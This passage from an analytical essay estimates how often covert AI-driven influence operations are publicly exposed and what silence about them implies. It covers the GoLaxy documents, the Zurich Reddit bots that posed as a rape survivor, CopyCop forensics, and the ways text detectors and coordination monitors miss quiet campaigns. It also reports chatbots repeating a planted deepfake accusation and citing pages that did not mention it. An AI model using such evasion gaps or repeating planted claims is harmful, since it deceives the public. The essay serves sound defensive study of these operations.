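But much of the programme was meant to silence critics, not win an audience. The user described false complaints filed to get dissidents' accounts suspended, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to threaten a dissident. According to some reports, targets had posted less or given up. A search of public posts would reveal little of this, and share counts would not measure it.

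Investigators had already seen parts of the programme. In August 2023, Meta attributed the Spamouflage network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. That October, Voice of America reported on fake obituaries of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive, and the user later described that hoax as one of the programme's operations. In May 2024, OpenAI linked the network to a website that the user also mentioned. The public could therefore have known about several pieces for about two years before OpenAI described the organisation behind them in February 2026. Detection looks earlier if one counts from the first reports of the posts than if one counts from the description of the programme.

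### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University (not the Goldstein of the 2023 forecast), received a link from a colleague to 399 pages in Chinese. They appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein first thought the files were spam, then asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Chinese, to study them with him.

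The papers describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles of individuals and uses DeepSeek's model to run invented personas tailored to each target. They include files on 2,000 American public figures, among them at least 117 Republican members of Congress. Defense One (2025) reported that the researchers had concluded GoLaxy ran campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but added that there was no public confirmation of direct government control. The company denied building a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, according to the researchers' own essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). It described its business as commercial intelligence.

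In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson have put the papers online, so others can check the translation and interpretation. The papers are good evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell, but weaker evidence that the personas were ever used on anyone, because a firm's internal slides may describe a product that doesn't work yet. When The New York Times asked GoLaxy for comment, pages began to disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships. This is consistent with a cover-up, but a company with an embarrassing, unfinished product might also have removed the pages.

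GoLaxy is also one firm among many. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes a Chinese industry in which for-profit companies are part of the state's censorship, surveillance and propaganda work. Only GoLaxy's documents reached Goldstein, and they can't be used to estimate how many similar firms have kept theirs private.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Users post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

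For each post, the team's software generated 16 candidate replies with models such as GPT-4o and used another model to pick the best in a knockout tournament. It posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. In one version, the software first used a model to guess the target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but accounts still posed as a rape survivor and as a trauma counsellor.

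Counts of the comments differ. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) studied an archive of 1,532, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783, with 137 deltas. The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the team excluded deleted ones. The AI comments earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the version, against about 3% for human commenters. The people targeted had asked for counter-arguments, unlike most people scrolling through social media.

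The experiment is useful for estimating *d* because the team always meant to reveal it afterwards, so the public would have heard about it whether or not Reddit caught it. That makes it a fairer test than an operation known only because somebody detected it. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team told the forum it had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them (62%) within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else.

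Yet the remaining 13 accounts kept posting for months, and nobody exposed the operation. According to the team, users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had not known about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators first filed an ethics complaint with the university, then told their members on 26 April in a post that listed the 13 accounts (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

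A platform can therefore detect most accounts but few operations, because an operator needs only some accounts to survive. The 13 surviving accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, roughly 0.2% of the forum's 7,000. A single trial isn't enough to establish *d*, though. If the true chance of exposure over four months were 50%, half of all such trials would end the same way. The team also had an easier task than a propagandist, since it wasn't pushing one message that readers might have noticed across many threads.

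The comments had a recognisable style in hindsight. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of them claimed an identity for the author and 65% appealed to personal experience. They also made more appeals to authority and used more outside sources than human arguments in the same forum. But Jaidka and Ahmed already had the list of accounts. Someone looking for the pattern beforehand would have had to pick it out from thousands of genuine comments a day.

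### What investigators can learn from text alone

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest forensic study so far. It covers CopyCop, a network of fake news websites that the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516 uses to spread its stories. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, a team of threat analysts, exposed many of the network's French-language sites in 2025. The study compares 2,646 articles from 84 of these sites with 2,385 articles by human journalists at a French press group.

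The best evidence was text that a model had left in the articles by mistake. Another model searched for such remnants and found them on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, they included comments on the model's own task, such as a note that the original story did not mention President Macron. One article contained a ten-point checklist of the operator's instructions, with notes on how they had been followed and a remark that one did not apply. The instructions included rewriting the story in French, removing mentions of other media, condemning Macron and Zelensky, and writing positively about Putin. In a further 81 articles, the model adopted a role, usually that of an expert with 30 years of experience.

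Icard and colleagues also counted 42 articles with stray English, but some of it, such as an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from a website template. Even with those articles included, remnants appeared in 238 articles, or 9% of the total. The other 91% might be just as artificial, but someone who saw only one of them would have no such remnants to judge by.

Repetition supports the same conclusion. Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the human-written ones. This is weaker evidence of AI use, because copying and pasting by people also produces repeated sentences.

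To find out which model wrote the articles, the researchers had seven models rewrite each one and measured how much the text changed. Models tend to alter machine-written text less than human text, presumably because it already resembles their own output. The results supported Insikt Group's view that the operators used Meta's Llama 3 family, and suggested that they also used models from the French company Mistral. This evidence points to likely model families, but it doesn't establish the exact model or who wrote the prompts.

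CopyCop used Llama 3, an open-weight model, so AI developers probably could not see the operation. Investigators found it anyway, because fake news sites have to be public to work. Using an open-weight model therefore does not by itself keep an operation hidden. But Icard and colleagues began with sites that others had already exposed, and their methods are much better suited to showing how a known operation worked than to finding an unknown one.

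### How often detectors are wrong

Software that estimates whether a model wrote a text has improved, but its error rates depend heavily on the kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on web pages from before capable language models existed. The detectors wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 5.2% of these pages as AI-written, depending on the detector and the type of website. Each detected about 72% of fully AI-written texts in a standard benchmark. On text that a person and a model had written together, one detected 94% and the other 34%.

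Detectors have done better in other tests. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them, so the test can't rule out that error rate. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that the leading general-purpose models now match specialised detectors, with almost no false alarms. The false alarm rate was higher on newer texts, though some of those may have been AI-written. Researchers can no longer be sure that a recent text was written by a human, which makes detectors harder to test.

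Influence operations often write short posts, which are the hardest for detectors to classify. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a threshold set to flag 1% of human passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) may flag far more at 20 tokens, because scores vary more among short human texts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that one common detector could reliably recognise only one model, GPT-4o, in Reddit comments. *CrisisFake* (2026) also describes social media as harder for detectors than many of the usual benchmarks. Text written partly by AI is a further difficulty. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false alarm rate on essays rises about tenfold if its "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts are also counted.

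Small error rates matter because operations are rare. In the Zurich experiment, about 14 of the 7,000 comments posted each day were the researchers' AI comments. If the moderators had run a detector that catches 72% of AI texts and wrongly flags 3% of human ones, it would have caught 10 of the 14 but also flagged about 210 of the other 6,986. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged comments would have been the researchers'. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would have been only 7 false alarms beside the 10 correct flags, making the list useful to the moderators.

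Even that assumes nobody else in the forum used AI. If ordinary members had written 2% of the other comments with a chatbot, a perfect detector would have flagged about 140 of theirs along with the 14. AI-written text is evidence of an influence operation only if something else connects the accounts.

Investigators look for coordination, meaning accounts that post the same text or links or post at the same moments. Platforms rarely reveal which accounts belonged together, so *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detection methods by inserting AI-written campaigns into 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels. Detectors that rely on identical text, shared links or timing failed once the campaigns avoided those patterns. A method that compares meaning across languages found the loud campaigns but not the quiet ones. It also produced more false alarms for some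 political perspectives than for others, so a platform that relied on it might treat one side's genuine supporters as fakes.

Detection systems trained on past operations have a related weakness. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, note that collections of known operations always lag behind current practice. Their method needs no labelled examples and looks for accounts with unusual timing and language. It did better than earlier methods on five real operations, but all five were already known.

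The *false alarm rate*, *f*, is the chance that investigators would report an operation when none existed. It should be far lower than the detector's false positive rate, 3% in the example, because investigators normally check flagged accounts by hand and look for links between them before publishing. This caution also lowers *d*, since operations whose accounts are only weakly linked never reach a public report.

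### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works for any two lists of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has found 20 operations in a year and a group of outside researchers has found 15, and that 5 are on both lists. The company caught 5 of the researchers' 15, or one third. If it caught one third of all operations, and that third is 20, there were 60:

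total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different operations. The other 30, half of the total, went unseen.

The estimate is rough because it relies on so few cases. An overlap of 4 instead of 5 would give 75 operations, and an overlap of 6 would give 50. It also depends on matching cases correctly. Companies invent their own names for operations, and if an analyst doesn't notice that two names refer to the same operation, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

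The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. Tips break this assumption. Suppose the company tells the researchers about 3 more of its cases. Their list grows to 18 and the overlap to 8, and the formula gives 20 × 18 / 8 = 45. There are still 60 operations, and the two lists still contain 30 of them, but the estimate of unseen operations has fallen from 30 to 15. Tips are common. For example, Meta gave OpenAI the lead for No Bell. Careless operations also lower the estimate, because they are easy for everyone to catch and so appear on both lists.

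The estimate can instead be too high if the observers specialise, because few cases will then be on both lists. For example, one team might look mainly for Russian operations and another for Chinese ones.

Adjusting for tips cannot account for operations that neither observer could have caught. Suppose that 40 more groups run a local model and work only through private messages. The true total is then 100 operations and the lists contain 30 of them, but the formula still gives 60. The blind spot share *b* is 40 out of 100, and estimating it requires other evidence, such as a leak, a defector or a test with planted operations. The two-list estimate is best read as the number of operations that present methods can catch.

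### Did monitoring improve in 2025 and 2026?

Operations that use commercial chatbots have become easier to detect. Developers now publish detailed cases, including some in which the operator used their model only for paperwork. Checking whether text is AI-written has also become cheaper. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* puts the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with a general-purpose model called Sol, against $376 with Pangram. At Sol's price, checking every comment in r/ChangeMyView would cost about $190 a day, and probably less, because comments are shorter than the documents in that test. Some operations have also been exposed quickly. The fake Talarico video appeared on 20 October 2026, and by 2 November the Council on Foreign Relations was describing it as linked to Russia.

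*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US federal government was working less closely with the states and with industry ahead of the midterm elections. This matters because each observer sees only part of an operation, and a company that finds suspicious text may need someone else to connect it to a foreign agency. Telegram, where much wartime propaganda circulates, publishes no data on takedowns.

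On balance, *d* has probably risen for careless operators who use hosted models, and risen less or even fallen for those who run their own. A longer list of exposed operations in 2026 could reflect better monitoring, more operations, or both.

### A range for *d*

The ranges below are judgements, not measurements, of the chance that an operation is publicly exposed within two years. A small operation has at most a few dozen accounts on one or two platforms. A large one has hundreds of accounts or dozens of websites and runs for months. An operation of any size is highly effective if it changes the opinions of a substantial part of a national audience. The chance of exposure is the share of operations that present methods can catch (1 − *b*, where *b* is the share in the blind spot) multiplied by the chance that such an operation is caught. For a small operation, this gives a range from 4%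 (0.2 × 0.2) to 30% (0.6 × 0.5).

| Kind of operation | Blind spot share, *b* | Chance of exposure if catchable | *d* over two years, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% to 80% | 20% to 50% | 5% to 30% |
| Large | 10% to 30% | 60% to 90% | 40% to 80% |
| Highly effective | 10% to 40% | 50% to 90% | 30% to 80% |

The range for small operations is low mainly because 13 accounts in the Zurich experiment escaped notice in a closely moderated forum, and because coordination detectors failed to find quiet campaigns in *TeleTwin*. Large operations have more staff, accounts and websites, and any of these can reveal them. Investigators exposed CopyCop even though it probably used open-weight models, and they found parts of the "cyber special operations" years before they understood the whole. Someone who thinks most large operations are still hidden could defend a figure below 40%, but would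 need to explain why so many of the known ones were careless.

The range for highly effective operations is the least certain, because there is no confirmed case to learn from. Changing many minds normally requires reaching many people, and some of them will be journalists, political opponents or researchers with a motive to investigate, which is a reason to set *d* high. But an operation might succeed through private conversations or through trusted local people who don't know whom they work for, and operations of that kind are the hardest to detect from outside. The range covers only the chance that an operation is exposed, and the chance that anyone would show how many opinions it had changed is much lower.

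## Working out what silence is worth

*Silence* means that nobody has publicly reported the thing looked for over a stated period. Sceptics take the silence about covert mass persuasion as a sign that there is nothing to report. Others answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Each side has a point, and we can judge how strong it is by estimating the detection probability, *d*.

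### What the saying gets right

Doctors often call a clinical trial "negative" if it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected that most such trials have not shown that the treatments are equally good. One trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment for bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested it needed 1,800 patients, but it had 100, which gave it only a 5% chance of a significant result even if a worthwhile difference existed. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

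That 5% is the trial's *d*. At the usual threshold, a test also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when the treatments don't differ. A "negative" result was therefore about 95% likely whether or not they differed, so it gave readers no evidence about which was true.

Many weak negative results can look like strong evidence that something has no effect. When researchers combined 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, they found that the drugs reduced deaths after heart attacks by 22%. Yet only five of the trials had found a significant effect on their own, and doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value. If the drugs had done nothing, chance would have produced about one significant result, so five already suggested that they worked.

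Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, defends the opposite slogan, that in probability theory absence of evidence is always evidence of absence. The two slogans are easier to reconcile once one asks what "no evidence" means. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* does this with the example of Bigfoot. The lack of evidence counts against the creature's existence if explorers searched and found nothing, but not if nobody searched. Altman and Bland likewise advise readers to ask first whether there is any information at all.

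Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, used the saying against critics of the Iraq war who pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, doubt that he was entitled to use it. That depends on how likely a search would have been to find such weapons if they existed.

### The likelihood ratio of silence

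Suppose the claim is that some covert operation put text from a language model in front of at least ten million people last year, and that nobody has reported one. Take a starting probability of 30%, and let *f* again be the false alarm rate. The blog post *Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence* (2005) handles problems of this kind by listing four cases, which here have these probabilities:

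- an operation, and a report of it: 0.3 × *d*
- an operation, but silence: 0.3 × (1 − *d*)
- no operation, but a report of one: 0.7 × *f*
- no operation, and silence: 0.7 × (1 − *f*)

Silence rules out the two cases with a report. The odds between the other two are the starting odds, 0.3 to 0.7, multiplied by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

This is the likelihood ratio of silence. If false reports never happen, *f* is 0 and the ratio is 1 − *d*. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical years like the last one, 300 with such an operation and 700 without.

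| *d* | Operation reported | Operation, but silence | No operation, and silence | Probability of an operation after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 240 | 700 | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 150 | 700 | 17.6% |
| 0.9 | 270 | 30 | 700 | 4.1% |

At *d* = 0.5, for example, 150 of the 850 silent years had an operation. Silence lowers the estimate in every row, so Yudkowsky's slogan is right about the direction. But at *d* = 0.2 the estimate falls by less than five points, so ignoring the silence would make little difference. The slogan's "always" holds only when *d* is greater than *f*. In the octreotide trial they were equal, so silence gave no reason to change the estimate.

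A small false alarm rate hardly changes the value of silence. With *d* at 0.5, raising *f* from 0 to 0.05 moves the result from 17.6% to 18.4%. The false alarm rate matters far more when a report appears, because the likelihood ratio of a report is *d* / *f*. With *d* still at 0.5, a report raises a probability of 30% to 96% if *f* is 0.01, but only to 68% if *f* is 0.1. Even reputable news organisations make false reports. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that Der Spiegel published an obituary of the elder George Bush in 2012, while he was still alive.

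Silence is more informative when coverage is wide. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% have answered. If the probability that a single burglary took place starts at 30%, silence from 99% of residents lowers it to about 0.4%, while silence from 10% lowers it only to 28%.

For a highly effective influence operation, a defensible range for *d* was 30% to 80% over two years. Two years of silence about the operation itself would then lower a starting probability of 30% to between 23% and 8%. Silence about the operation's effect is much weaker evidence, because hardly anyone measures effects. If there was only a 10% chance that somebody would have documented a real change in opinion, the lack of any such finding lowers 30% to 28%.

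### Why the average must stay at 30%

Anyone who finds silence reassuring must find a report alarming, and the arithmetic fixes by how much. At *d* = 0.5 there was a 15% chance of a report, which would have raised the estimate to 100%, and an 85% chance of silence, which lowers it to 17.6%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is

0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 17.6% = 30%

At *d* = 0.2 the two parts are 6% and 24%, and at *d* = 0.9 they are 27% and 3%. They always add up to the starting 30%. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses its title as the name for this rule, which is also known as the law of total expectation. A small chance of a large rise in the estimate has to balance a large chance of a small fall. If a reader could expect the evidence to raise the estimate on average, the estimate should already have been higher.

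Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described in 1631 how their accusers broke this rule. They took a prisoner's fear as proof of her guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because witches were thought to put on a bold front.

Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, made a similar argument in February 1942, after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. He told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the west coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Warren took it to mean that a fifth column, a secret group of enemy supporters, was waiting for the right moment. But sabotage would surely have convinced him of the same thing.

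Both sides of the debate over AI persuasion can make this mistake. An alarmed commentator might treat every exposed operation as proof of mass persuasion and every quiet month as proof that operators have got better at hiding. A sceptic might treat every failed operation as proof that the method doesn't work, and dismiss every successful one by assuming its audience already agreed.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

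For most people, silence means not having seen something in the news. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied how people reason from this silence in several works, including the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In an essay for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply worldwide, because he assumed he would have heard about it. Goldberg calls this reasoning the "no news shortcut". It works well for judging whether the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, but badly for judging conditions in a local prison, which the press may never cover.

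*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, by Bayruns García, sets out Goldberg's five conditions that together make an inference from silence reliable. There must be a source that reports on the subject. It must reliably uncover and publish what happens. Enough time must have passed for it to do so. The person must have seen no report, and must be someone a report would have reached.

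AI companies, government agencies and research groups all publish reports on covert operations, and *d* measures how reliably they uncover such operations. The time condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of exposure over two years, with the same risk each month. Its chance of exposure in the first three months is only about 11%, so three months of silence lower a 30% estimate to 28%.

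A published report may also fail to reach a particular reader. Goldberg cites the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on "partisan coverage filtering", in which an outlet's choice of stories reinforces its audience's political beliefs. Someone whose usual news sources never cover influence operations has a personal *d* close to zero, whatever investigators have found.

Bayruns García imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s. A colleague tells Jim that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. Jim doesn't believe it because he thinks the local paper would have reported it. The stops are real, but Jim hasn't heard about them because of racial injustice. An operation aimed at exiles or speakers of a minority language could similarly go unreported. Silence about operations aimed at such groups is therefore weaker evidence that none exist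 than silence about operations aimed at a US Senate race.

Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that where coverage is good enough, lacking evidence to justify believing a claim is enough to justify believing the claim is false. Coverage of covert persuasion is not that good. Even if *d* is 0.8, the top of the range, silence lowers the probability of a claim that started at 30% only to 8%.

Fossil hunters work with far lower detection probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils as the central example in a 2009 paper on absent evidence. If two groups of animals share an ancestor, intermediate species should once have existed, but few dead animals become fossils and people find few of those. Suppose the chance of anyone having found a particular intermediate species is 1%. Failing to find it then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.99, which hardly counts against the shared ancestor, while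 finding it would be strong evidence in favour.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that this kind of case is a problem for the probabilistic view. As Brewer describes that view, absence counts only when finding evidence is highly expected, yet scientists who study the distant past appeal to absence when it isn't. Under the formula, absence counts whenever *d* is above *f*, but the change is very small when finding evidence isn't highly expected. Brewer would instead use absence as a starting point for investigating the assumptions around a hypothesis. For covert persuasion, that would mean testing whether anyone could have seen such an operation, as the Zurich researchers did unintentionally on Reddit.

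### Many looks that find nothing

Investigators look more than once. If the looks are independent and *f* is 0, the likelihood ratio for *n* looks that find nothing is (1 − *d*)^*n*. With *d* = 0.5, five such looks give a ratio of 0.5^5, or about 0.03, which lowers an estimate of 30% to 1.3%.

This exaggerates what five looks can tell us, because a share *b* of operations is in the blind spot, invisible to all of them. If *d* is now the chance that a single look catches one of the others, the ratio becomes

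*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)^*n*

With *b* = 0.3 and five looks at *d* = 0.5, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.32. More looks cannot bring it below 0.3.

| Silent looks at *d* = 0.5 | Estimate with no blind spot | Estimate with *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 11.4% |

After about five looks, more looks of the same kind add almost nothing. Only a different kind of look, such as a leak of internal documents, can reduce the blind spot. If a new method were certain to catch half the operations in the blind spot and also found nothing, the lowest possible estimate would fall from 11.4% to 6%.

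The looks must also be independent. Five newspapers covering the same OpenAI investigation count as one look, and two companies that share leads count as fewer than two independent looks.

Uncertainty about *d* also makes repeated silence weaker evidence. Suppose there is no blind spot and *d* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A single look still has a 50% chance of success on average. But the probability that five looks all miss an operation is 0.33 if *d* is 0.2 and almost zero if it is 0.8, averaging about 0.16. That is about five times the 0.03 for a known *d* of 0.5, so the estimate falls only to 6.6%, rather than 1.3%. If there is an operation, a long silence suggests that the looks were poor.

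### No events in *n* trials

Statisticians have a shortcut for events that have not happened yet. If none of *n* patients has had a certain reaction to a drug, the *rule of three* puts the upper 95% confidence bound for the rate of that reaction at 3 / *n*. The 3 comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no reactions:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 3 / *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in more than 30 patients.

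*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) applies the rule of three to a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound for the new agent is 3 / 167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old risk. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no serious reactions in 167 patients.

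Suppose investigators had studied 60 influence operations and found no large effect on opinion in any of them. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of operations with a large effect at 5%. If there were 200 similar operations a year, up to ten of them could have a large effect. Mass persuasion could therefore be happening somewhere even if few operations achieve it.

The rule assumes independent trials, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Influence operations fit these assumptions badly. The same staff at one agency may run several operations, and the chance of success may rise as models improve. Investigators can also only study the operations they know about, which may be the clumsiest.

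*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For example, if investigators would notice a large effect in only one case out of ten, the 60 operations provide about as much evidence as six, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 50%.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance on drug safety advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that people happen to send in. Public exposures of influence operations similarly depend on who notices and who chooses to publish.

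An upper bound is also different from a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. If the false positive rate is at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, Casey's chance of having the disorder is about 2%. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, makes it 5%, and a rate of zero would make it certain. The upper bound, though it may seem cautious, therefore makes the disorder look less likely than the best estimate does. Likewise, a reader who has never heard of a false report about an influence operation should set *f* above zero but below the highest value the record allows.

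### The operation that leaves no trace

A perfectly secret mass persuasion operation would leave no trace. Its *d* would be 0, so silence would be as likely with it as without any operation. Someone who believes in such an operation is therefore right that silence doesn't count against it, but can't use silence as evidence for it either.

A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* makes this point about Warren's argument by distinguishing between an active fifth column, one lying low and none at all. The lack of sabotage makes the first less likely and the other two more likely in the same proportion, so the odds between those two don't change.

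The same happens with a blind spot of 0.3. Of the 300 imagined years with an operation, present methods could catch the operation in 210 and could not in 90. After a long enough silence, only those 90 are left, along with the 700 years with no operation. The probability of a hidden operation has risen from 9% to 11.4%, and the probability of any operation has fallen from 30% to 11.4%. The odds of a hidden operation against none are still 9 to 70.

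Silence doesn't make it more likely that there is an operation. Warren's argument is tempting because silence does make it more likely that an operation is well hidden *if* there is one.

The case for a perfectly hidden operation therefore depends on its starting odds, which are lower because staying hidden is an extra condition. "A hidden operation reached millions of people" cannot be more probable than "an operation reached millions of people". Someone who gives the broader claim 30%, and accepts a 10% to 40% chance that such an operation would stay hidden, has to start between 3% and 12% for the hidden version. Starting higher would require positive evidence, for example about what the operators can do.

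One reply to the objection itself is that large effects tend to leave traces even when their cause is hidden. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) recalls the search for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain disturbances in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers measured the disturbances but never found the planet. If a secret operation changed the minds of millions, polls or voting might likewise show a change that nobody could explain.

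Suppose such an unexplained change would appear 40% of the time if a hidden operation had a large effect, and 20% of the time otherwise, because opinion often moves for unknown reasons. If no such change appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, and the remaining 11.4% falls to 8.8%. The reply is weaker against a small or slow effect. It fails against an operation that prevents a shift in opinion, because then there is no visible change to explain.

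The search for Vulcan is also a warning against reading too much into an unexplained change. The disturbances were real, but no hidden planet caused them, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained them.

### Common errors

Most mistakes about silence are noticeable in the way someone argues, before any calculation.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating a place nobody searched as empty | The speaker can't name who looked, where, or for how long |
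| Giving silence no weight at all | The speaker says silence means nothing, but would treat an exposure as important news |
| Counting every outcome for the same side | Asked what the opposite news would have meant, the speaker draws the same conclusion |
| Taking "it could be hidden" as "it is probably there" | The speaker's estimate goes up after a quiet year |
| Counting one look several times | A long list of articles leads back to a single company report |
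| Using the *d* of an easier claim | "Somebody would have caught them" appears as an argument against an effect that nobody measured |
| Judging too early | The silence covers a few weeks, but exposures usually take months or years |
| Using an upper bound as an estimate | "At most 5%" has become "5%" a few sentences later |
| Rounding a small remainder down to zero | "Unlikely, given what we have seen" has become "it isn't happening" |

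## Checking whether chatbots repeat planted claims

A *planted claim* is a falsehood that an influence operation puts online. If a chatbot repeats it, the claim can reach people who never see the operation's posts, through a source they chose to ask and may trust. The potential audience is large. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 900 million.

A planted claim can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. A chatbot with web search reads pages while it answers, so a new falsehood can turn up within hours. Developers also train later models on web text, which is slower but can affect answers even without a search. Some researchers call flooding the web in the hope of either result "LLM grooming". Their main suspect is the Pravda network. According to *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), it consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites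 that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Some evidence suggests that governments can affect chatbots' answers through training. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But those governments control much of what anyone publishes in their language, which no covert operation can do in English.

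Covert operations have a better chance of getting chatbots to repeat their claims in a *data void*, a topic on which little reliable material exists. The topic may be new, like an accusation made this morning, or too obscure for any newspaper to have covered. A chatbot that searches for it finds mostly what the operation has published.

### The Talarico video

The fake video about Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, was one of two that an account on X posted the day after early voting opened. In them, a man using the name of one of Talarico's former pupils falsely accused him of a sexual assault in 2012. The real former pupil told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

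The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) attributes that count to Alethea, a threat intelligence company. X took down the posts and suspended the account, but a week later copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

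On 21 October Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, attributed the videos with high confidence to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that uses the CopyCop websites. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reached the same view, partly because accounts that shared the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. In 2024 the group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president.

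By the morning of 21 October, some chatbots were repeating the false claim. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked them whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention it.

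Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for the story that day and found nothing from established outlets. Its own fact-check and NewsGuard's were among the first reliable pages about it, so the data void had begun to close about a day after the video appeared.

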